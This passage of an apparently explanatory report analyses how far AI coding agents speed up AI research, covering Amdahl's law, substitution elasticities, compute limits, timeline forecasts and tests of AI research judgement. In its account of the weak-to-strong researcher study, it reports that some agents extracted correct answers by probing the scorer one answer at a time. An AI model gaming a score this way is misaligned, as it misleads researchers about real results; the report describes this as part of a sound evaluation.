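At this point, more reliable agents would help her more than faster ones. Doubling the agents' speed again would save 3 hours, while halving the review time would save 7.5. If review took 54 minutes for each hour the work used to take, it would cancel the gain, a possibility four of Owen's interviewees raised in 2024.

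Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, include review in an economic model of software production. AI output is worth nothing in the model until someone reviews it, and a parameter sets how much output a person can review with a given amount of effort. Full automation is the limiting case in which a person can review an unlimited amount of output with that effort. In the example above, an hour of review covers work that used to take four hours of engineering.

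Review also changes how far the engineering share falls. If checking the agents' code counts as engineering, the share falls from 60% to 34%, rather than to 13%. If it doesn't count, the share falls to about 10%, although the researcher spends the week the same way in both cases.

### Doing more engineering because it is cheap

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of tasks. But people usually do more of something when it takes less time, and more engineering can sometimes replace other work. In the attention project, the researcher could test eight window lengths rather than think hard about which two to test. She could also ask an agent for a tool that displays the results more clearly, which would save her time interpreting them.

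The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily engineering can replace other research work. If engineering becomes s times as fast and people divide their time to get the most research done, the amount of engineering done relative to other work rises by a factor of s^σ. With engineering ten times as fast, this ratio stays the same if σ is 0, roughly triples if σ is 0.5, and rises tenfold if σ is 1.

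The standard formula has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [p·E^ρ + (1 − p)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, E is the amount of engineering and R is the amount of other work, all measured as multiples of what they were before agents. If agents speed up only the engineering, and people are free to move hours between the two, the overall speed-up is:

S = [p·s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

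Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law again. METR compares this case, called fixed proportions, to left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones.

The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but its result approaches s^p as σ approaches 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the speed-up is 10^0.6, or about 4, and it has no upper limit as s increases. Engineering also stays at 60% of the researcher's time, because the researcher does ten times as much of it in the same number of hours.

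The next table uses the same 60% baseline share and tenfold speed-up of engineering. It also shows what happens if nobody can move hours from one kind of work to the other.

| σ | Speed-up if hours cannot move | Speed-up if hours can move | Engineering share if hours can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 32% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 60% |
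| 2 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 94% |

Under fixed proportions, there is no gain unless people can switch tasks. The researcher would have ten times as many experiments ready to run but the same 40 hours to plan and interpret them, so most would go to waste. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 2.2 only if she spends the time she saves on the other tasks.

Switching to other work is easy enough for one person who does everything. It is harder in a company where some people build infrastructure and others design experiments, because an engineer with a free afternoon may not be able to interpret someone else's results. The company can change the balance by hiring and retraining, but this takes time, so the gains soon after agents arrive may be closer to those in the column without switching.

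The best available estimate of σ comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With all three generations of AI tools in use, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These figures fit an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage of production and the human effort required at the next. A blog post of the same name (2026) compares this to a car factory that makes tyres much faster but still has the same number of chassis.

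The 0.25 estimate may not apply to AI research. A software release has to work for its users, so someone must review nearly all of its code, while a researcher can run a rough script once and delete it. Research may therefore allow more substitution than shipping software does. The estimate also covers substitution between successive stages of software production, not between engineering and research judgement.

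Neither end of the table, Cobb-Douglas or fixed proportions, seems right for large speed-ups. Under Cobb-Douglas, making engineering 1,000 times as fast would make research 63 times as fast, so the same 40 hours of thinking would have to cover 63 times as much research. Under fixed proportions, no number of extra tests could save an hour of thought. The true σ is probably somewhere in between, and it may well fall as agents improve, because the researcher learns less from testing the eighth window length than from testing the third.

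All these versions leave out compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates a separate elasticity, between research compute and labour, which the next section discusses.

### When time is a good measure of importance

The elasticity hardly matters for small improvements. If engineering takes 60% of the time and gets 10% faster, the overall gain is roughly 60% of 10%: 5.8% under fixed proportions, 5.9% under Cobb-Douglas and 6.0% when σ is 2.

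If a researcher divides her time well, a task's share of that time shows how much a slight speed-up of the task would be worth. She shifts hours towards whatever is most useful until the last hour spent on each task is worth the same. If an extra hour of planning were worth more than the last hour of debugging, she would debug less and plan more. An hour saved is therefore equally valuable on any task, and a slight speed-up saves hours in proportion to the time the task takes.

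Economists know a version of this result as Hulten's theorem. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes it as weighting the logarithm of each reduction in task time by the time people originally spent on the task. The formula also works for large changes if people do 1% more of a task whenever it takes 1% less time, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. If they respond more or less strongly than that, the formula becomes less accurate as the change gets bigger. For a tenfold speed-up, the answers in the table range from 2.2 to 6.4, so the change is far too big to rely on the formula.

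Shares of time can also mislead because people don't always divide their time well. Kwa lists convenience, fun and company policy among the things that influence how they divide it. If a researcher spends ten hours a week polishing scripts because she enjoys it, those hours raise the engineering share without making engineering more important. An agent that polished the scripts would free up the ten hours, but she could also have freed them up by stopping.

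A task's share of time indicates the value of spending a little more time on it, but doesn't measure how much the task matters overall. Choosing the question for the attention project took an afternoon. An AI that halved that time would save only two hours, but one that chose a better question could double the value of all the work that followed. Owen's interviewees thought planning was vital even though it took little time.

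So the small share of time spent on planning doesn't limit what better planning could achieve. A reply in the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that excellent choices of experiments could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but adds that a process can still get stuck at its slowest step.

### What the observed share can show

In principle, a company could tell which case applies by tracking engineering's share of time as engineering gets faster. The share falls sharply if engineering and other work are needed in nearly fixed proportions, stays the same under Cobb-Douglas, and rises if engineering is a good substitute for other work.

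But the share is not enough by itself. Suppose it started at 60% and is now about a third. At least three explanations fit:

- Engineering is 10 times as fast and σ is 0.5. Research has sped up by 2.9.
- Engineering is 3.2 times as fast and the proportions are fixed. Research has sped up by 1.7.
- Engineering is 10 times as fast, the proportions are fixed, and review takes a quarter of an hour per former hour. Research has sped up by 1.6.

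To tell these cases apart, the company needs to measure separately how much faster the engineering has become, preferably on tasks that people would have done anyway. It also needs to record review time as its own category. In a time log with a single "engineering" category, the first and last cases would look almost identical, even though research gained nearly twice as much in the first.

METR's July analysis combines time shares with the amount of code people produce. If each person produces M times as much code as before, then M equals the speed-up per hour multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. Kwa took M to be 8, from Anthropic's figure for code merged per person, and assumed that coding had taken half the time before AI. His model then links each value of σ to a time share:

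| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% |

Fixed proportions don't appear in this table because they could not produce eight times as much code. If coding took half the time and every unit of it needed a matching unit of other work, even instant coding could only double the output of both. Kwa also considers a σ of 0.3 implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code. He concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, and suggests that Anthropic's records of time use could narrow the estimate.

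This is a clever use of very little data, but it assumes the new lines of code are as useful as the old ones. If agents write longer programs to do the same job, or people ask for code they barely need, the true M is lower and fixed proportions are harder to rule out. Fixed proportions would be possible if the true M were 2 or less. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times.

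This estimate and the 0.25 from GitHub may not contradict each other. Kwa assumes that researchers freely move their hours to wherever those hours are most useful. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed in their main results on how gains pass from one stage to the next, and they describe this as a simplification.

### Hours of labour and days on the calendar

The figures so far cover only hours of labour, but how soon a result arrives also depends on time spent waiting. Suppose the 100-hour project takes ten working days of ten hours each, plus two four-day training runs. If the researcher can't work on the project during a run, it takes 18 days. Agents cut the labour to 4.6 days but don't shorten the runs, so the project now takes 12.6 days. That makes the project only 1.4 times as fast, even though the labour is 2.2 times as fast.

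She can spend the waiting time on other projects. In 90 working days, she used to have enough hours for 9 projects and now has enough for 19, if she can overlap them and there are enough chips for more than twice as many runs. (The next section considers whether there are.) But if each project depends on the result of the one before, she can't overlap them, and would finish 7 projects in the same 90 days, up from 5.

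Kwa distinguishes between serial uplift, which is as useful as having every researcher work faster at everything, and parallel uplift, which is as useful as having more researchers. The two would be equally valuable if all projects were independent. Serial uplift is much more valuable for a long chain of dependent steps, because extra researchers can't start a step until the previous one is finished. Most research mixes independent and dependent steps. For example, tests of different window lengths can run side by side, but the decision to keep full attention in every sixth layer had to wait until the short window had failed.

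Agents can also save labour without saving calendar time, or save calendar time while saving little labour. If an agent takes three hours to do a job that would have taken a person three hours, it saves all of the person's labour, but the result arrives no sooner. An agent that restarts a failed run at two in the morning may save only five minutes of labour, but the run finishes seven hours earlier than if it had waited for someone to arrive at work. Monitoring may therefore matter more to the pace of research than one would expect from its small share of the working week.

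### Writing code as a way of thinking

Amdahl's law also requires that engineering and thinking be separate activities, so that speeding up one does not change the other. Owen's Participant 8 doubted this. As mentioned earlier, this interviewee thought that researchers come to understand a new experiment partly by writing it themselves. Researchers also need to remember the decisions they made in case something goes wrong later. Another participant raised a similar concern, and Owen adds that researchers may need to work through an experiment's details before they can understand its results or come up with the next hypothesis.

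The coding agent's mistake in measuring how many requests the simulated chips could handle, described earlier, shows how this can happen. A person writing that calculation would at least have had to think about when to start and stop timing, though people get this wrong too.

The more of the engineering that doubles as thinking, the smaller the speed-up. Suppose 20 of the 60 engineering hours do, and the researcher continues to write those parts herself. Agents reduce the other 40 hours of engineering to 4. Her project then takes 40 + 20 + 4 = 64 hours, a speed-up of 1.6. The ceiling is about 1.7, even if the agents' work took no time. The baseline share is effectively 40%, because she could hand over only 40 of the original 100 hours.

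Handing over all 60 hours could leave her worse off. She would understand the experiment less well and might choose the next one badly, but her time log would show only the full speed-up of 2.2.

Many research managers already work without writing code, yet they still choose research directions and interpret results, often for several projects at once. This is the best reply to the claim that researchers must write code to understand it. If that were true, we would expect senior researchers to get worse at their jobs as they stopped coding, and companies would be wrong to put them in charge.

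This reply has two weaknesses. Most senior researchers spent years writing code before they stopped, so their success doesn't show that someone could develop the same judgement without that practice. Second, the people they manage understand the experiments and can warn them when something looks odd. An agent would have to do the same, and in 2024 Participant 2 found that AI explained its own code less well than a human engineer would.

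Even so, Participant 8 values facing the decisions, which doesn't always require writing the code. An agent could list the choices it made, such as which part of a run to count, and ask the researcher to confirm the important ones. That would take some of her time, but much less than writing all the code. Since the objection mainly concerns new kinds of experiment, it seems to justify subtracting some prototype code from the baseline share rather than rejecting the calculation.

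### Work that was not worth doing before

When engineering takes less time, people take on projects they would never have started without AI, which makes it easy to overestimate the gain. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more they achieve in the same time. If people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task, uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks.

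The three measures of uplift differ widely in the running example. The old project would take 46 hours instead of 100, so uplift on old tasks is 2.2. In the Cobb-Douglas case, uplift in value is 4. The researcher now spends 60 of every 100 hours on engineering that would have taken 600 hours by hand, plus 40 on other work. Without AI, all of this would take 640 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 6.4. If someone asked her how long her current work would have taken without agents, her answer could be accurate and still overstate the increase in the value of her research by more than half.

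The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has cut the time they take. Suppose a tool for browsing old experiments would have taken a researcher 40 hours to write by hand, and an agent can produce it with one hour of her attention. She didn't build it before, so it was worth less than 40 hours to her, but she builds it now, so it is presumably worth at least one. Her net gain is then somewhere between zero and 39 hours. Counting it as 39 hours saved takes the top of that range, when the true gain could be close to zero.

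Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began making personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had made almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

Kwa describes similar projects at METR, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He points out that such work still has some minimum value if people choose sensibly. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and someone then decides to do it, each hour the task would have taken by hand must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of the work they would otherwise do.

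Estimates of time saved therefore need a discount before they can be applied to research. METR's February analysis of coding-agent transcripts (2026) treats its time-savings figure as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly for this reason. A later METR survey (2026) asks about speed and value separately.

Not all the new work is trivial, though. Some of it at Anthropic was exploratory. A researcher who can try eight window lengths may find that one works for a reason nobody had thought of. That finding could still be useful even if she had expected too little from the search to spend weeks doing it by hand.

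## Whether ideas, experiment choice or compute limit progress

Testing eight window lengths instead of two helps the researcher only if shorter windows were worth studying and she has enough chips for eight runs. If a shortage of good ideas or compute limits progress, a company's models might improve only a little faster even if agents took over all of its engineering.

### Whether good ideas are scarce

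A badly chosen project wastes the engineering that goes into it. Forethought's interviewees suggested that it could count as a kind of bug when someone who is confused about a question builds an experiment and realises from the results that the question was misguided. Faster coding means the mistake wastes less time, but the researcher still learns little from it.

Another argument is that AI companies are rich, so if routine engineering were the bottleneck, they would have hired engineers until it no longer was. Whatever still limits them must be harder to buy, and research taste is the obvious candidate.

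The hiring argument is weaker than it seems. A sensible company hires engineers until the next one would add about as much value as they cost. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the argument implies that one more year of engineering is worth roughly $300,000 to the company, which is still substantial. If an agent could do the same work for $10,000, the company would want much more of it. Agents can also finish some jobs many times faster than a person, while hiring more people often doesn't speed up a single job.

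Hiring also creates work. A team of 5 has 10 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, and a team of 20 has 190. An agent that speeds up someone who already understands the project avoids most of this coordination, but a company that adds hundreds of agents may not. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that even AI workers might "just create more work for each other", because they would have to review each other's code. Another thought AI workers might coordinate better than people, since many of them could be copies of the same model.

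Faster implementation can also partly make up for mediocre taste. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's ideas works, and she has time to test three. Her chance of finding at least one that works is 27%. A colleague with twice her success rate would have a 49% chance with three tests. But if agents let the first researcher test ten ideas, her chance rises to 65%, higher than that of the colleague who still writes code by hand.

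This assumes she can recognise the idea that works. Small tests can mislead her because some techniques fail on small models but succeed on large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A researcher who tested it only on small models would have dropped it, however many tests she ran.

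Anthropic reports that working with Claude has produced far more new ideas, initiatives and tools than it can pursue, so a shortage of ideas doesn't seem to be limiting its progress. Some of these ideas are probably not worth pursuing, though, and a longer list makes it more important to choose well.

### A forecast that separates taste from coding

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, and it treats coding and research taste as separate skills. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A later one is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the research taste of the best human researcher and could replace all the human researchers too.

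In the model, automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste in choosing experiments makes each one more valuable. Research effort is roughly the number of experiments multiplied by their average value, so doubling either one doubles the total. Unlike better taste, however, running more experiments requires more chips. As coding gets faster, the company runs short of compute, and further improvements in coding matter less and less.

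The AI Futures Project expected research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, to drive the fastest scenarios. It modeled what would happen after full automation if only taste kept improving. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, so there would be no runaway acceleration. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would be quicker than the last. The group's previous model left out experiment compute, and adding it made the forecast date for superhuman coding about a year later.

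In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier since its last update. They also adopted a new preferred method for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their AI timelines in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group,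 had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of them now expect one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Several methods support the new date. Extending the recent improvement in taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

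Lifland and colleagues also looked at only those simulations from their model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September. This would seriously weaken the argument that taste will stay scarce, but it was inferred from METR's estimate rather than observed directly, and the inference holds only if the model combines coding, taste and compute correctly. If coding contributes more than it does in the model, AI could have produced the same acceleration with worse taste. This remains possible because Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier forecasts were wrong.

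### Testing AI's research judgement

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested research judgement more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They asked whether a model could predict which of two ideas would work better before anyone had tried them. They took competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and counted the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as better.

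GPT-4.1, after training on 6,000 pairs of ideas and with a tool for finding relevant older papers, picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Choosing at random would be right half the time, so the model would help a team that could test only one idea from each pair.

Without this training, GPT-4.1 got only about 52% right, and other leading models did little better. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and had to pick the correct winner both times to get credit. Random guessing on each viewing would score 25%, so the untrained models may have had some skill.

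The comparison with people is less solid than the 77% figure. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language models and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate specialist on each topic, the human total rose to 27, two fewer than the system's. The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a researcher would spend before committing weeks to a project.

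The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. In both projects, someone else had proposed the ideas and chosen the benchmarks. Choosing between two written proposals is a useful part of research taste, but research taste also includes noticing when both proposals address the wrong question.

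Anthropic tested how well Claude models could choose the next step in real research projects. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's own choice was better.

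Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic tested both models on the same moments, so the increase is reasonable evidence of improvement. But because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers went wrong, the results are poor evidence that Claude has better judgement than they do.

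Anthropic also tested the models at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall. It would win more than half only if researchers took detours at more than about two thirds of their decisions.

A model that is usually worse than the researcher can still be useful. She could ask for its suggestion at every decision and follow it only when it seemed better than her own. This would help if she could spot the good suggestions, but unlike the Claude that acted as judge, she wouldn't know how the session turned out when she decided.

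The test also mixes research and engineering. Finding out why a training run keeps crashing, another of Anthropic's examples, is debugging under all three definitions. A model could get much better at such problems without getting better at deciding what the company should study next.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They had nine Claude agents work on how to train a strong model using only the unreliable judgements of a weaker one. This is a problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

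The score was the share of the gap in performance that a method closed:

Gap recovered = (method's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's best result − weak model's result)

The strong model's best result comes from training it on correct answers. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong model's best was 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code with each other. Their work cost about $18,000 in total.

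The comparison somewhat favored the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could also invent new methods, while the people were adjusting old ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

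Even so, the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems not used to develop it, so cheating doesn't fully explain the result. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had not adapted the method well enough.

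The most important human contribution may have been a list of research directions. When each agent started with a different, loosely described direction, the group improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without the list, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions. Wen and colleagues consider it debatable whether this kind of research needs taste or just diversity.

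Trying many different ideas can replace good judgment about which to try here because the experiments were short and easy to score. Each training run took less than two hours on models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the agents could test many ideas even if many were bad. They couldn't have searched this way if each idea had needed a month on thousands of chips, or if nobody had known how to tell a good result from a bad one. The researchers expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations.

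### What five researchers said about compute

Forethought's interviews dealt with expensive experiments. In March 2024, the five interviewees imagined replacing each person at their company with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in thinking. The copies ran on their own chips, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. This table shows how much sooner the researchers thought progress would arrive.

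| Interviewee | Usual time for the progress | Time with 900 times the thinking | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

All the speed-ups are far below 900, mainly because compute is limited. One interviewee said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labour would not help enormously.

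The answers also depend on the period. Interviewee 4 expected a speed-up of 10 for the first three years of progress, which would then take under four months, but only about 3 over ten years. This would make sense if the copies quickly used up the improvements that need little compute. Interviewee 5 instead expected a speed-up of 3 for the first three years and a larger one over ten.

The interviewees disagreed most about how much more extra thinking could get out of the same chips. Interviewee 5 thought running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible would save 15 to 20%, while Interviewee 3 thought it would make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast. Interviewee 5 estimated a 5% improvement from better allocation of people and compute, and Interviewee 3 estimated an improvement of between 10 and 100 times.

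Coding time was a bigger constraint on small experiments than on large ones. A small experiment may take days to write and an hour to run, so faster coding allows many more of them. Bugs delay large runs less, because researchers usually fix them at small scale first. Automated engineering should therefore help most with work like the attention project, at least until the researcher needs to test her idea at full size.

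The interviews give a rough estimate of how much extra labour speeds up progress. If 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast, and every doubling of labour has the same proportional effect, then each doubling speeds up progress by about 7%. If 900 times the labour makes progress 20 times as fast, the figure is about 36%.

The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic. If each doubling of research labour speeds up progress by 7%, AI would have had to multiply the company's research labour by about 180 to produce that acceleration. At 36% per doubling, the multiple is only a little over 3. Either the lower estimate understates the effect of labour, or the 1.7 is too high, or the first few doublings help much more than later ones. The last explanation seems quite likely, since a company with plenty of unused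 ideas for small experiments can gain a lot before it runs out of chips.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, also in March 2024, Sholto Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make Google's Gemini programme about five times as fast. On the same assumption about doublings, each doubling of compute would add about 62%, more than even the most optimistic of Forethought's interviewees expected from doubling labour. These are all guesses by a handful of people, made before agents could do much research. But they suggest that a company choosing between doubling its chips and doubling its staff should usually choose the chips.

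### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to answer the same question by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute, using data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources. An elasticity above 1 means that extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops extra labour from helping.

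Whitfill and Wu use price changes to estimate how easily compute and labor can replace each other. Over the decade, wages rose relative to the price of compute, and companies used more compute per employee. A stronger response to the price change implies that one input can more easily replace the other. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

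But an experiment in 2024 needed far more compute than one in 2014, because the models were much larger. Whitfill and Wu's second model therefore replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments got more expensive. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

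The next table shows what these two elasticities would mean for a company that gets more labour but no more compute or near-frontier experiments. It uses equal starting weights for the two inputs and includes a third elasticity, between the other two, for comparison.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
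| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

The same 27 data points are consistent with anything from no gain to a 35-fold one. At 0.5, a company could still nearly double its research effort, but no more than that. A modest speed-up is therefore possible even if compute is a bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu were mainly interested in whether there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without any extra chips. They consider this possible if labour and compute are good substitutes. Otherwise, each improvement would have to make the next one so much easier to find that human researchers alone could eventually have set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

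Each model has a serious weakness. The basic one ignores the growth of the largest models, and its result changed when Whitfill and Wu accounted for that growth, which should not have happened. The second depends heavily on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second model is meant to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

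Both models also use headcounts that include sales and operations staff, and the data end in 2024, before any company had suddenly gained several times as much research labour. How companies responded to gradual price changes may be weak evidence of what happens when agents do most of the coding.

Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett (2025) and Ho (2026), as well as Whitfill and Wu, when they warn of a compute shortage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves this out of its model, so its results don't cover the case in which chips run short.

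Forethought's interview study accepts that compute would probably be a bottleneck, but argues that abundant AI labour could get significantly more out of each chip. Agents could watch every run and stop hopeless ones early, catch subtle bugs before they waste a run, and design each experiment to be as informative as today's best. A company could also shift towards work that needs few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. This argument seems strong for a speed-up of 2 or 3 times, but for much larger speed-ups it depends on optimistic estimates like Interviewee 3's being right.

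### How a compute budget caps the gain

Suppose a team has 200 hours of labour and 1,500 chip-hours a week (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Each experiment takes 12 hours of engineering, 8 hours of other work and 100 chip-hours. Labour therefore caps the team at 10 experiments a week, although it has enough chip-hours for 15.

Agents then make the engineering ten times as fast, which cuts the labour for an experiment from 20 hours to 9.2.

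| Situation | Experiments labour allows | Experiments chips allow | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Engineering ten times as fast | 21.7 | 15 | 1.5 |
| The agents also take a fifth of the chips | 21.7 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Each experiment then needs half the chip time | 21.7 | 24 | 2.2 |

The engineering share and the agents are the same as in the earlier calculation that gave a speed-up of 2.2, but the team's speed-up is now only 1.5 because it has enough chips for only 15 experiments. If the team had already been using all its chips before it adopted the agents, it would have had no speed-up.

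The third row is included because AI agents also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A company can move chips from one use to another, but this leaves fewer for the original use. If a company divided its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, moving a third of its training chips to research would double its research compute, but its next model would be smaller or arrive later.

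In the last row, the team gets past the compute cap by doing more engineering. Its 12 experiments a week take only about 110 of its 200 hours, so it can use the other 90 or so to write faster routines and programs that stop bad runs early. Once each experiment needs only half the chip time, labour becomes the limit again and the speed-up returns to 2.2. Engineering and compute are therefore not entirely separate inputs, because performance engineering uses labour to run more experiments on the same chips. Agents have become good at some of this work.

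Choosing better experiments would help even if the team still ran only 12 a week. If one in five experiments is useful, the team got 2 useful results a week before it had agents and gets 2.4 now. If two in five were useful, it would get 4.8. When compute is the limit, a tool that helps researchers choose experiments can therefore be more useful than one that helps them write code.

Efficiency engineering also has a limit. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm saves compute on experiments and on the company's largest model in the same proportion. If the company uses the savings to train a larger model, an experiment at close to that size takes as big a share of its chips as before. The limit matters less for questions that small models can answer, such as whether a short attention window loses facts from early in a document. To test ideas that work only at large scale, the company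 needs more chips or a better way to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If it could predict them from runs a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one takes now.

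## What happened to output as coding was automated

If automating engineering speeds up AI progress, companies that have handed much of their engineering to agents should already be getting more done. They are producing more code. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI said lines of code changed per researcher had risen 7.45-fold, close to the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic. It is much harder to tell how many useful experiments or better models have come from that code.

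### More code per person

Anthropic warns that its eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Amdahl's law supports this. If engineering was 60% of the work, even instant coding would allow only 2.5 times as many projects of the same kind, so the rest of an eightfold rise would have to come from longer programs or work that people used to skip.

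Epoch AI tried to measure the effort behind the code instead of its length. It studied the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, where 41 core contributors have worked on the program since April 2025. For each accepted set of changes, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to produce the same result without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor had worked on the changes, and added up each person's hours for each day.

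| Quarter | Days with contributions | Days with 12 or more hours of estimated effort | Days with 24 or more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

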